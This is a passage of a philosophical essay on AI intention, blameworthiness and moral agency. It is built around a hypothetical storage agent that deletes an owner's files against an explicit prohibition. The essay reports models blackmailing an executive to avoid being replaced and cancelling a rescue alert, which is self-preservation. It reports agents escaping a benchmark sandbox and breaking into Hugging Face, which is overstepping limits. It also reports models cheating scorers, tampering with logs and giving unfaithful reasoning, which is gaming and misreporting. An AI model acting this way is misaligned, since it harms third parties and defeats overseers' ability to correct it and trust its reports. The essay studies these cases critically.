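We can apply the same test to version C. Suppose the agent can either delete the files or leave them alone, and it values only meeting its savings target, at 10 units. Deleting the files is then worth 10 and leaving them is worth 0. We guarantee one result at a time, whatever the agent does, and check whether leaving the files becomes worth at least 10.

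| Result we guarantee | How it might come about without the agent | Value of leaving the files | Did the agent intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bill falls to the target | The storage provider cuts its prices | 10 | Yes, as its end |
| The folder is empty | The provider clears the folder overnight | 10 | Yes, as a means |
| The owner loses its data | The owner loses the key to its encrypted files, which still take up space | 0 | No |

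In the last row, the agent would still delete the files, because unreadable files cost as much to store as readable ones. Guaranteeing both the saving and the loss would make leaving the files worth 10, but guaranteeing the saving alone would do the same, so guaranteeing the loss is unnecessary.

The agent still does not intend the owner's loss if it minds that loss a little. Suppose it counts the loss as −3. Deleting the files is then worth 7, and leaving them when the owner will lose its data anyway is worth −3. Ward and colleagues' definition would not distinguish an agent that regretted the harm from one that was indifferent to it or one that never considered the owner. They chose to capture direct intent and leave out indirect intent. To establish that the agent accepted the loss, we would have to show separately that it expected the loss and chose deletion anyway.

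Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner distinguish intention from their "degree of blameworthiness", which measures how much the action raised the probability of the harm compared with an alternative. The degree is reduced if the alternative would have required a sacrifice from the agent. We don't much blame Bob for letting Tom die, for example, if Bob could have saved him only by giving up his own life. If deleting the data makes its loss certain, and the owner had a 1% chance of losing it anyway, the degree is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 before any such reduction. By this formula, an agent can be almost fully blameworthy for a loss it did not intend. The formula assumes that the agent can be blameworthy at all.

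Like the definition of an actual cause, both definitions depend on the choice of variables. In the loop version of the trolley case, the bystander intends only to hit the man if the model has separate variables for the hit and his death, but also intends his death if the model combines them. Similarly, if a model of version C has a single variable for "the folder is empty and the owner's data is gone", then the agent intended the loss. Separate variables fit the case better, since an owner with a second copy would have had an empty folder and no loss. But the agent's intention depends on whether its own model separates them, which few people are in a position to know.

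Ward and colleagues try to avoid this difficulty with a behavioural test. We change the agent's circumstances so that a result is guaranteed, and see whether its behaviour changes. An investigator could run the agent from version C again with its savings target already met. If it now left the files alone, that would be evidence that it had deleted them to meet the target. The test is reliable to the extent that the system adapts to changed circumstances as a rational agent would, and Ward and colleagues concede that it is unclear how far language models do this.

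When the researchers tried the test on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, it mostly gave sensible results. They instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", and it hinted at yellow fruit until the user said the word. It did not stop when the user said "apple". In a trial that went wrong, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Read naively, this means that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Perhaps GPT-4 did not recognise what the text was until the user named the explosive. Or it may have recognised this from the start, and the added remark made it give more weight to avoiding harm. The teaching could have been intentional only if the second explanation is correct, and the researchers could not determine from the test which one was.

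### Whose intention is it?

Some scholars think such tests look for intention in the wrong place. In *Computer systems* (2006), Deborah Johnson lists what traditional accounts of action require. The agent must have mental states, these must cause an outward movement, and the movement must affect someone whom it can help or harm. She grants that computers can meet every requirement except having mental states. Even if we described a computer's internal states as beliefs and desires, it would still lack an "intending to act".

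Johnson uses "intending to act" to mean the step from having reasons to acting on them. In her example, John and Jack have the same beliefs and desires about Mary, but only John picks up a gun and shoots her. John formed an intending to act and Jack didn't, and Johnson traces the difference to their freedom. Some computers are unpredictable too, but she argues that we have no way of knowing whether their unpredictability is like human freedom in the way that matters for morality.

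Johnson does not consider computers morally neutral. Her example is a landmine that kills a child years after a war. No one else was nearby or meant to kill that child, but the mine was ready to explode under pressure because its designer made it that way and soldiers buried it there. She describes this readiness as the mine's own intentionality, which comes from its designer and has no effect until someone uses the mine. In her view, designer, device and user act together, and the same is true of a program that learns for itself how to get into other people's computers. Its makers may not know exactly what it does, but that only means they are taking a risk.

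Her account works well for the mine, since its designer built it to explode under pressure. It fits Version C less well. The company's intentions explain why the agent was looking for savings, but neither the company nor the developer intended it to override an owner's prohibition. On Johnson's view, the people involved may have been careless, but the agent cannot intend anything, so nobody deleted the files deliberately. That conclusion is possible, but it depends on her claim that computers can *never* have intendings to act. If we cannot know whether their unpredictability resembles human freedom, we can make only the weaker claim that nobody has shown that it does.

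Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, assume that AI programs, or at least current ones, do not have intentions in the way humans do. They worry that a company might escape liability by giving a job to a program, because much of the law makes liability depend on intention. They propose that the law either presume that programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions, or ignore intention and hold the people who build and use the programs to a standard of reasonable care. American tort law already treats a person who knows that a result is substantially certain as if he had desired it.

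They also explain why the law should be stricter with programs than it sometimes is with people. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that a man who had made threats online understood their effect, because a looser rule might deter others from lawful speech. That concern doesn't apply to a program, which has no liberty to protect and won't stay silent for fear of prosecution.

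For version C, Ayres and Balkin's presumption would treat the owner's loss as intended if it was foreseeable, whereas the test of Ward and colleagues gave the opposite result. The two do not conflict, because Ward and colleagues try to find out what the agent intended, while Ayres and Balkin want courts to be able to act without knowing that. Ayres and Balkin's premise that programs lack intentions is more open to dispute, and they state it without arguing for it. If intending a result just means choosing in the pattern that Ward and colleagues describe, some programs already have intentions. If it requires a conscious mind or Johnson's kind of freedom, no experiment on behaviour alone could settle whether programs have intentions.

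### Blackmail in simulated companies

Experiments can show whether AI systems choose harm as a means to a goal. In June 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from several companies. The researchers gave each model a harmless business goal and control of a fictional firm's email. The model could learn from the messages that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair.

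Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the replacement. In the version that Anthropic used to compare them, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Instructions not to use personal information as leverage made blackmail less common but did not end it. In a more extreme scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room and the model could cancel the alert that would bring help. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs.

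The models' written reasoning often mentioned the ethical problem before they went ahead. Grok 3 Beta's reasoning described blackmail as risky and unethical, but justified by the threat of being wiped. The experiment also included something close to a behavioural test of intention. The blackmail almost disappeared when the researchers removed both the planned replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the firm's plans. This suggests that the models were putting pressure on the executive as a means to an end, so the harm was closer to the burglar's broken window than to the factory owner's fish. That makes these cases more deliberate than version C.

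Anthropic acknowledged that the scenarios were artificial. The scenarios left the models few options besides failure and harm, and made the compromising facts hard to miss. Claude Opus 4 also blackmailed far more often when it stated that the situation was real (55.1% of runs) than when it stated that it was in a test (6.5%). If it believed it was in a test, it may not have expected anyone to suffer.

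Anthropic has since reported that its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) onwards do not blackmail in this scenario. However, a newer model may recognise a well-known test, which weakens this as evidence of good conduct. Other kinds of knowing violation have continued. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that models cheated in its tests by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. It concluded that the models were aware that this went against the users' intentions. By the summer of 2026, The Decoder reported, METR had documented dozens more incidents of misbehaviour across all the major AI companies.

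### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

The most serious known case happened outside a simulation. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings of two research groups that investigated, METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately were using an unauthorised message board. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

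According to The Decoder, OpenAI earlier said that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark. METR's investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the program that scored their answers worked. The order of events supports METR's account. Greenblatt reports that within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked across the whole benchmark, and that they then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept cheats, in part by tampering with logs. Once the agents had this cheat, they needed information about the scorer more than stolen solutions. Still, the 700 agents may not all have had the same motive, and some may have just followed suggestions on the board.

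On either account, the agents were not trying to hurt Hugging Face. They broke in to get a better score, and the trouble this caused the company was a side effect. The break-in itself is much harder to describe as an accident. The agents' attempts to tamper with logs look like concealment, and they would have had little reason to conceal anything unless they had some representation of what the scorer or its operators would reject. The investigators' report also describes an agent that called the activity malicious in its reasoning and declined to take part, so at least one of them had the information needed to recognise that it was wrong.

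METR has asked AI companies to investigate the "motives" (METR's quotation marks) behind such incidents and how training produced them. The question about training resembles Johnson's point that a machine's aims have a human history. But METR also treats those aims as something to discover in the machine, which nobody would do with a landmine.

### Can we trust what a model writes about its reasons?

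Much of this evidence is text that models produced before or while they acted. A language model writes its reasoning the same way it writes everything else, one piece of text after another, and the reasoning may leave out what actually determined the action. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested this by adding hints about the answer to test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

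Records can also be false. noze reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined in the Hugging Face investigation were spoofed.

Written reasoning still has some value. If a model writes out a plan step by step and then carries it out, the text is good evidence that the plan guided its actions, particularly when the task is too hard to do without writing anything down. METR found even simple monitoring of written reasoning useful for detecting cheating, and considered it promising for detecting more harmful actions. An admission of a violation also deserves more weight than an innocent explanation, since a model that has learned to please its evaluators has little to gain from admitting one.

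The log in version C is therefore better evidence of what information the agent had than of why it deleted the files. To find out why, an investigator would have to run the agent again, first with the savings target already met and then with the prohibition removed. If the agent deleted the files whether or not the prohibition was in its log, we would know that the prohibition had no influence on the choice. We still would not know whether the agent had considered the prohibition and decided not to follow it, or had copied it into the log and never used it again.

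## Which abilities would make a machine a moral agent?

Suppose an investigator establishes that the agent in version C took the prohibition into account, put the savings target first and deleted the files on purpose. A fox that waits until the farmer has gone indoors also acts on purpose, but nobody thinks it has done wrong. To judge the deletion as the agent's own wrongdoing, we would have to regard the agent as a moral agent, and philosophers disagree about what that takes. Some think it takes inner experience. Others think certain abilities are enough, such as learning, recognising a moral reason, or stopping because of one. If abilities are enough, engineers could build a moral agent without knowing whether it feels anything, and investigators could test for one.

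### Good and evil without a mind

The least demanding of these accounts comes from two Oxford researchers. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argue that something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. They call this "mind-less morality". In their usage a moral agent is anything that can be a source of good or evil actions, and an agent of any kind must meet three criteria:

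- Interactivity: it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- Autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus. (Even a ticking clock does this, so the word means less here than it does to engineers.)
- Adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Whether something meets the criteria depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer has chosen to look at. For example, an office worker who uses the storage agent from the backup case sees the tasks she gives it and the commands it sends. One week it compresses old files, a file is damaged, and from then on it leaves old files alone. At her level, the agent has changed its rules. An engineer sees a program with fixed numerical settings and a growing file of notes that the program reads before each task. At his level, the rules are the same and only the input has changed. Floridi and Sanders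 would say that the agent is adaptable at her level but not at his, and that it makes no sense to ask whether it is adaptable without naming a level.

They then define morality as a threshold on the features observed. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if any action violates it. If we count the files that the storage agent deletes without the owner's permission and set the threshold at zero, the agent is evil in all three versions of the backup case, even version A with its coding error. If we also observe whether the log contained a prohibition, we can set a threshold that the agent violates only in version C. The choice of level isn't arbitrary, because some levels suit a purpose better than others. But to choose the level that suits questions of blame, we must already know what matters for blame, and the three criteria don't settle that.

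Floridi and Sanders separate accountability from responsibility. A program is accountable if it is the source of a good or evil action, so that people can evaluate its conduct and correct it. Responsibility requires more, and they do not attribute it to programs of this sort or claim that an evil program deserves blame. The distinction is useful when many programs interact and no person has been careless, because we can still say that something bad was done and look for the program that did it.

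Critics object that the account admits too much. Floridi and Sanders accept that animals and organisations can be moral agents too. But a spam filter that learns from its user's corrections and empties its folder every night also meets the three criteria, and it would count as evil when it throws away a letter from the hospital. In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Himma argues that the criteria omit the ability to deliberate on reasons, which people have and dogs lack, although both perform acts.

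*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, a reply to Floridi and Sanders, objects to their choice of level of abstraction. A user may be unable to tell a program from a person, but the designer can see the table of instructions that controls the program. The reply concludes that a program that cannot modify that table is not a moral agent, and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does. Brey (2014) prefers to call technological artefacts "moral factors", meaning parts of a network of people and things that have moral implications. His term is better for questions of blame because it lets us discuss the spam filter's part in a harm without suggesting that the filter might be guilty.

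### From companies to machines

Courtenage (2023) notes in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* that companies are commonly regarded as moral agents. A company has no brain of its own, so it may seem that a computer could be a moral agent too. The philosopher Christian List argues from companies to computers in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He starts from the social sciences, where economists explain what a firm does by attributing goals and beliefs to the firm itself. He argues that if we can't explain something's behaviour without attributing a property to it, we have a provisional reason to think that it really has that property. This applies to firms and states, but not to a group of pedestrians who happen to be in the same street.

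List calls something an intentional agent if it has states that represent how things are, has states that represent how it would like things to be, and can act on its environment to bring the world closer to its goals. Dennett held that anything we can usefully predict by attributing such states to it is an intentional system. List requires the states to really exist, and treats successful prediction only as evidence that they do. They can exist in a brain, a computer or an organisation. He suggests that a company is an artificial intelligence whose hardware is social instead of electronic.

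The storage agent plausibly meets these conditions, but so does a fox. List argues that an agent must also meet the familiar conditions of control and knowledge to be fit to be held responsible, though reasonable access to the relevant information is enough to meet the knowledge condition. He also requires moral agency, which is the ability to judge one's choices right or wrong and respond appropriately to those judgments.

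A company can meet the condition for moral agency through its compliance department or ethics committee. An outsider can object to a policy, the company can defend it with reasons, and sometimes it changes the policy because the objection was good. List calls such a company "conversable", a word he borrows from the philosopher Philip Pettit. He contrasts it with animals, which we can influence but not persuade.

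One might object that a company is conversable only because the people in it are, and a program has no people in it. List replies that different mechanisms can make something conversable, just as different hardware can make something an agent. His reply shows that the comparison with companies doesn't rule machines out, but the comparison gives little reason to think machines can meet the condition, since every conversable company is made up of conversable people. List did not claim that any truly conversable AI system existed when he wrote.

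In version A the agent does not meet the control condition, because the coding error determined the folder. Version B is less clear. The agent did not know the files were off limits, but it had access to the permission it misread, and List counts reasonable access as enough. In version C the agent had the prohibition in its log and could have left the files alone, so its responsibility depends on whether it can make moral judgments and respond to them.

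A current language model can discuss whether deleting another firm's files is wrong, so it at least outwardly meets the first half of List's condition for moral agency. The second half, the ability to act on such judgments, is harder to assess. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, Grok 3 Beta described blackmail as unethical and then did it anyway. People also do things they consider wrong, and we don't conclude that they lack the capacity to do better. So we need a way to distinguish an agent that failed to act on a reason from one that was never able to.

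### Recognising reasons and acting on them

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza look at the process that actually led to an action, which they call the mechanism, and ask what it would have led the agent to do if given different reasons. Suppose one shoplifter would have put the goods back if a guard had walked in, while another has a compulsion so strong that she would have taken them in front of a policeman. Only the first shoplifter's mechanism responds to reasons.

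Fischer and Ravizza require that the mechanism be able to recognise reasons in an understandable pattern across a range of situations, and that some of these reasons be moral ones. A man who thinks £1,000 is too much for a concert ticket but sees no objection to paying £2,000 for the same seat does not recognise reasons in such a pattern. The mechanism must also be able to act on reasons, but the standard for this is much lower. There only needs to be one possible situation in which the agent has sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason. Fischer and Ravizza argue that a mechanism that can react to one such reason can react to any, so an agent who recognises a good reason and ignores it can't claim to have been unable to act on it.

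Accounts that base moral agency on responsiveness to reasons do not require that the agent could have done otherwise in exactly the same circumstances. A computer program may be bound to produce the same output from the same input, but on these accounts that does not excuse it, provided that a different reason in the input would have led to a different output.

In version A, the faulty code would have picked the wrong folder whatever reasons the agent had, so the agent is not responsible. In version B, the mechanism may respond well to reasons, and the agent's excuse, if it has one, is ignorance. To assess version C, we could run the agent again with a note saying that the folder holds the only copies of a hospital's patient records. If it leaves the files alone because of the note, it can act on a moral reason, and its disregard for the original prohibition counts against it. If it deletes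 the files whatever the note says, it is more like the second thief. So the agent in version C is more blameworthy if it would have behaved better in other situations, which is also how we judge people.

Fischer and Ravizza add that the mechanism must be the agent's own. The agent must have come to see herself as someone whose choices affect the world, and as a fair target for other people's praise and resentment. This condition is much harder to test in a model than the other two, because a model can write that it sees itself this way whether or not it does.

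### What the machine fails to care about

We also blame people for what they don't care about. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (Altehenger, Menges and Schulte, 2024) uses this idea to argue that some present or near-future machines can be blameworthy.

"Blameworthy" here has what philosophers call the attributability sense, in which we attribute a bad quality to someone on the basis of her conduct. Suppose one woman steps on your foot because someone pushed her, and another does it because she wants to hurt you. Both steps hurt equally, but only the second is a reason to think the woman cruel and to disapprove of what she did. Being blameworthy in this sense does not imply that she deserves punishment or owes anyone an explanation, and blaming her need not involve anger or resentment.

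Altehenger and colleagues then compare two taxi drivers. Travis cares only about profit. Driving down a narrow lane at night, he sees a man lying in the road. He can't drive around him, and stopping or turning back would cost time. His passengers are deep in conversation and nobody else is watching, so he drives over the man. Tesber is a self-driving taxi with the same goal and the same information, and it does the same thing. If Travis is ruthless, it is natural to ask why Tesber isn't. The argument that it is has four premises:

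1. An agent is blameworthy for its behaviour if the explanation is that it has an intrinsic desire for something wrong or bad, or that it lacks an intrinsic desire for something right or good. (An intrinsic desire is a desire for something for its own sake.)
2. A machine like Tesber can have intrinsic desires.
3. Tesber has no intrinsic desire to avoid killing people.
4. The lack of this desire explains why Tesber drove over the man.

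The first premise comes from the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, and the third follows from the description of the case, in which Tesber wants only profit when it is on the road. The second and fourth premises need more argument.

For the second, Altehenger and colleagues consider four theories of desire. On the standard theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever you believe will bring it about, and Tesber tends to do whatever it represents as an efficient way to make money. A standard for belief strict enough to exclude Tesber's representations as too simple would probably exclude those of babies and most animals too. On another theory, a desire is a state whose function is to cause such behaviour, and engineers can design a state to have that function.

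Arpaly and Schroeder hold a reward theory of desire. A man learning to dance steps back at the right moment, his partner smiles, and he becomes more likely to step back next time. On their view, he desires her smiles because his learning system treats them as a reward. Many AI systems learn from rewards in a similar way. The fourth theory identifies desires with dispositions to feel pleasure or displeasure. Altehenger and colleagues claim only that nobody can rule out machine desires on this theory, because nobody knows which physical properties feelings depend on.

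The reward theory suits Tesber because Altehenger and colleagues imagine that Tesber keeps learning from its profits. It suits the storage agent less well, because developers typically reward a language model during training and then keep its settings fixed while customers use it. The agent still has the habits that the rewards produced, but it may no longer have a working reward system. It has desires on the standard theory, because it still does what it takes to reach its target, but it is doubtful whether it has any on Arpaly and Schroeder's reward theory.

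The fourth premise raises the problem of how an absence can explain anything. We may say that the crops failed because the rains did not arrive, but not because aliens did not bring eternal life to every creature on Earth, although that would also have saved the crops. Arpaly and Schroeder answer that the rains could easily have arrived. Similarly, Tesber's designers could easily have given it a desire to avoid killing people, and it would then have stopped. Altehenger and colleagues use this point to avoid blaming toddlers and dogs, whose biology prevents them from having such sophisticated desires.

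This is the weakest step in the argument. Two taxis might both want only profit and run over the same man in the same way. A programmer could easily have added the missing desire to the first, while the second's design was too rigid for anyone to add it. By this reasoning only the first taxi is blameworthy, although neither cares about the man at all. How easily someone could have changed a machine seems to reflect more on its designers than on the machine. Altehenger and colleagues allow that Tesber's designers may be blameworthy too, and hold that it doesn't matter who installed its desires, since Travis would be ruthless whatever had made him so.

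In version A, the agent resembles the woman someone pushed, because even an agent that cared about the owner would have run into the coding error. In version B, we would have to know whether an agent that cared would have rechecked the permission before deleting anything. Version C fits the argument best, because an agent with a strong enough desire to respect the owner's wishes would have left the files alone. If the agent has desires at all, it would be fitting to call it indifferent to the owner and to disapprove. This disapproval is milder than ordinary blame and would not make resentment or punishment appropriate.

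Many people will find it absurd to call a taxi blameworthy. Altehenger and colleagues reply that these people can treat the argument as evidence against its first premise or against the standard theories of desire. Other philosophers think caring means having certain emotions or making moral judgments, and on those views the argument would have to show that machines can have those emotions or make those judgments.

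### Can a norm govern an optimiser?

On these accounts, a machine could act on a norm, such as "respect the owner's wishes", instead of just becoming less likely to violate it. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, denies that language models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback can do this. In this method, people rank a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict the rankings by giving each answer a single score. Developers then adjust the first model to produce high-scoring answers.

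Sarma argues that an agent must meet two conditions before norms can govern it. It must treat some boundaries as absolute, so that no gain elsewhere makes up for crossing them. It must also have something like an alarm that interrupts whatever the agent is doing when it is about to cross one. Her example is a pilot whose instruments contradict each other in a storm. The autopilot goes on calculating the best course from meaningless readings, but the pilot stops relying on them because it would be wrong to continue.

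Sarma argues that training with a single score rules out both conditions. Accuracy, politeness and safety all become points on one scale, so each can be traded for the others. If accuracy is worth 100 points, the system will give it up for 101 points of user satisfaction. A refusal is just the answer that scores highest, and a clever prompt can change which answer that is. She thinks this explains why models flatter users, invent court cases and give reasons that had nothing to do with their conclusions. She also argues that an outside filter doesn't help, because the system still isn't governing itself. Version C looks like a good example, since a savings target overrode the owner's prohibition.

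But Sarma's argument confuses how a model was trained with how it works afterwards. When someone uses an ordinary language model, it calculates which piece of text is likely to come next, and often picks among the likely pieces partly at random. It does not look up a score, though scores shaped it during training, much as natural selection shaped the human brain. Sarma considers this comparison and says that selection favoured reproductive success but produced brains that work by their own logic, including mechanisms that can override an impulse. She replies that absolute boundaries would contradict a system that only maximises a score. This reply assumes that a trained model is such a system, which has yet to be shown.

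A single scale does not always lead a system to trade a boundary for other gains. Suppose a system loses 1,000 points for crossing a boundary, and no task offers a gain of more than 500. The policy with the highest score then never crosses the boundary. Sarma rejects even an infinite penalty because the system would still be maximising. But a system with a high enough penalty could behave identically to one with an absolute boundary. She accepts that observers can establish that the alarm is absent but not that it is present. By that standard, neither a machine nor a human stranger could pass a test for moral agency.

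Sarma also treats similar failures differently. When an overworked doctor approves a report without reading it properly, she says that he had the capacity to stop and did not use it. When a model carries on regardless, she says that it never had the capacity. This distinction would be reasonable if she had shown independently that models lack the capacity, but she has only given good reason to suspect that a model would abandon its principles if offered enough. We can test that by offering the model more.

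### Moral education

No one is born with the abilities that these accounts require. In *Moral Machines?*, a response to Wallach and Allen's book, Pritchard (2012) points out that Wallach and Allen hoped for gradual progress towards machines that people could hold morally accountable, but did not address moral development. Adults take children's moral development very seriously because they hope the children will become full moral agents. Pritchard asks whether there will be a comparable story about the moral education of machines that are not yet fully formed.

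A moral agent probably doesn't need to have had anything like a childhood, though his point could be read as implying that it does. Suppose a laboratory made an exact copy of a dishonest accountant, with all his memories and habits. If the copy cheated a client on its first afternoon, it would be strange to say that it had done nothing wrong because it had never been a child. Fischer and Ravizza's view gives less support to counting the copy as a moral agent, because they think an agent makes a mechanism her own through a process over time. Children typically go through this process when their parents begin to treat them as responsible.

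Pritchard's point is more persuasive as a point about evidence. When a ten-year-old says that stealing is wrong, we have usually seen her learn it. Perhaps she once took a toy and had to give it back, and later worked out that copying a friend's homework was similar. A language model has learned from vast amounts of human writing, much of it about right and wrong, so a good answer to a moral question is weaker evidence that it understands. Its training resembles an upbringing in that feedback changes later behaviour. But a child also has to go on living with the people she has wronged, and adults give her more responsibility as she shows that she can handle it, whereas the company in the backup case gave its agent the power to delete files from the start.

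We could look for something like moral learning after the deletion in version C. Suppose an employee explains to the agent why it should have respected the owner's prohibition. A week later, the agent has a chance to save money by cancelling another firm's reservation on a shared computer. A clerk who had understood the explanation would see that the two cases are alike. An agent that keeps no notes between tasks would not remember the explanation. One that does keep notes might conclude only that it should not delete backups. If it left the reservation alone too, that would suggest it had learned what was wrong with the deletion.

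### Testing a current language model

An agent built on a current language model meets Floridi and Sanders's criteria at the level of an ordinary user if it can run unprompted and keeps some memory of its work. It also meets List's conditions for intentional agency about as clearly as a company does. Whether it recognises moral reasons and acts on them is harder to establish. We could test this by running the agent from version C many times and changing one thing about its situation each time.

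| Change to the situation | What an agent that responds to moral reasons would do | What the opposite result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The note says the files are a hospital's only patient records | Leave the files alone | It doesn't act even on weighty moral reasons |
| The note expresses the prohibition in unusual words | Leave the files alone | It reacts to familiar phrases |
| The owner gives permission | Delete the files | It avoids deletion whatever the reasons |
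| The note contains only an irrelevant fact, such as the folder's age | Delete the files, if nothing else counts against it | Any note at all makes it stop |
| The prohibition stands, but the saving is a thousand times larger | Leave the files alone | Its respect for the owner has a price, as Sarma predicts |

Fischer and Ravizza require only one situation in which the agent acts on a sufficient reason, but a single good result would not be enough to show this, because a language model picks its words partly at random and may leave the files alone by luck. If it spared the files in 40 of 100 runs with the hospital note and 38 of 100 without it, the note probably made no difference. Results of 95 and 3 would be strong evidence that it did. The agent must also have no sign that it is being tested, because such a sign may change its behaviour, as seems to have happened in the blackmail experiment.

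There are some signs so far that models can act on moral reasons. Instructions reduced the blackmail in Anthropic's experiment but didn't end it, and at least one agent refused to join the Hugging Face attack. Neither case shows that models act on moral reasons in an understandable pattern.

We could also look inside the model. Sarma mentions research that found patterns in models' internal activity that appear to encode moral distinctions, but she replies that representing a norm is not the same as enforcing it. To test whether the owner's prohibition affects what an agent does, researchers could suppress the pattern that encodes it. If an agent that had been respecting the prohibition then began to delete the files, the pattern must have been helping to prevent the deletion. The same method could help show whether the agent in version C used the prohibition in its log or only copied it.

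All these tests have to keep the company's instructions in place, because they are part of the process that led to the deletion. The results therefore apply to the model together with its instructions. Suppose the same model reliably respects the prohibition when the company tells it to cut costs "without harming anyone else's data", but ignores it when told only to "cut costs". Calling the model itself indifferent to the owner would then be misleading, because the indifference depends partly on the company's wording.

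## Does blame require consciousness?

An agent could pass every test of responsiveness to moral reasons and still feel nothing. It might leave the hospital's records alone, turn down an enormous saving and apologise for an earlier mistake, yet lack what philosophers call phenomenal consciousness, the felt side of seeing red or having a toothache. Sentience usually has a narrower meaning, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad.

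Many people will think that blaming something with no experiences makes as little sense as blaming a car park barrier. To defend this view, they would have to explain why an agent needs experiences, in addition to its other abilities, to do wrong.

### Himma and the standard conditions

Himma starts with agency in general. Trees are not agents, because growing leaves is not an act. Dogs and people are natural agents, since biological processes explain their existence. A computer that met the criteria for agency would be an artificial agent.

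Moral agency requires more. A definition quoted in the survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) lists the capacities to make free choices, to deliberate about what one ought to do, and to understand moral rules and apply them correctly in the paradigm cases. Himma argues that every element of the standard account presupposes consciousness. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

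1. A moral agent must meet the standard conditions.
2. Nothing can meet those conditions without being conscious.
3. So a machine can be a moral agent only if it can be conscious.

Himma claims that the conditions require consciousness, not that machines cannot be conscious. This claim is controversial, and it is more plausible for some conditions than for others. A route planner deliberates in a minimal sense when it compares thousands of routes and selects one, yet nobody supposes that it has experiences. A defender of Himma could reply that the planner does not really deliberate, because it does not understand why anyone wants to arrive. But this reply relies on the condition about understanding, so we most need an argument that understanding requires consciousness.

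### Moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one but has no experiences. In *Moral zombies* (2021), the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz asks whether such a creature could be a moral agent. It would give to charity and betray its friends just as people do, but it would feel no joy at saving a life and no guilt at taking one. She thinks algorithms already resemble zombies in a limited way, because they make some decisions that people used to make, such as whom to hire, without feeling anything.

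We can set out her argument in four premises:

1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons and answer to others for what it does.
2. Acting for moral reasons requires understanding what harm is and caring about it.
3. Only a being that has felt pleasure or pain can understand what it is to hurt someone, and only a being that feels can care.
4. Algorithms feel nothing.

If all four are true, no algorithm is a moral agent, however well it behaves. Suppose a woman asks a zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, and the zombie steps back. Véliz doubts that the zombie has responded to her reason, since it has never felt pain. When a robot offers to carry someone's shopping, she thinks it is following an instruction. Its "values" can only be items on a list, perhaps with numbers for their weights. Following David Hume, she holds that beliefs alone do not move anyone to act morally.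 People imagine what their actions would do to others, and may flinch as they remember what pain is like.

Véliz admits she cannot prove that algorithms feel nothing, but she can't prove it of rocks either, and she puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks algorithms are sentient. Some of her other evidence is out of date. She wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, and that a killer robot cannot become a pacifist after considering the consequences of its actions. Language models often change course when someone gives them a reason in plain words, and at least one agent refused to join the attack on Hugging Face. Véliz could reply that these systems merely imitate a response to reasons. But if their behaviour is no longer evidence that they can't respond to reasons, she has to rely on the premise that understanding and caring require feeling.

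Véliz's premise does not require someone to have felt every kind of pain. A person who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. An obvious counterexample would be a woman born unable to feel physical pain. If she deliberately broke your arm, you would probably blame her, though she has never felt anything like it. Véliz can answer that this woman has known fear and disappointment. But practically every adult has, which means that experience with people cannot show whether someone could understand harm without ever having felt anything bad.

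The premise also fits some wrongs better than others. In version C of the backup case, the agent destroyed the owner's property despite an explicit prohibition, and the owner's complaint need not involve pain. Véliz might reply that property matters only because people mind losing it. That may explain why we have the rule, but a clerk can knowingly break a rule without thinking about its purpose.

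### Semler's robot

Semler (2025), by contrast, argues in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that a robot could be a moral agent without being conscious. She imagines computer scientists and philosophers trying to build one, giving it any sophisticated ability they like except consciousness. She argues that they could succeed because none of four capacities central to moral agency requires consciousness: intentional action, the possession of moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding. Floridi and Sanders also dispensed with consciousness, but they adopted less demanding criteria for moral agency, whereas Semler tries to keep the usual ones.

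Intentional action requires beliefs, desires and intentions. Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country, and she uses this belief when she takes her passport to Zurich, but having the belief doesn't feel like anything. Thea can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without any special feeling of wanting.

Moral concepts are harder, because we seem to know pain by feeling it. Semler replies that we can also know a great deal about pain from the outside. We can know that people in pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they act, and that causing it is bad. We rely on this kind of knowledge when we think about other people's pain. Similarly, a blind person has a concept of red, although she has never seen it.

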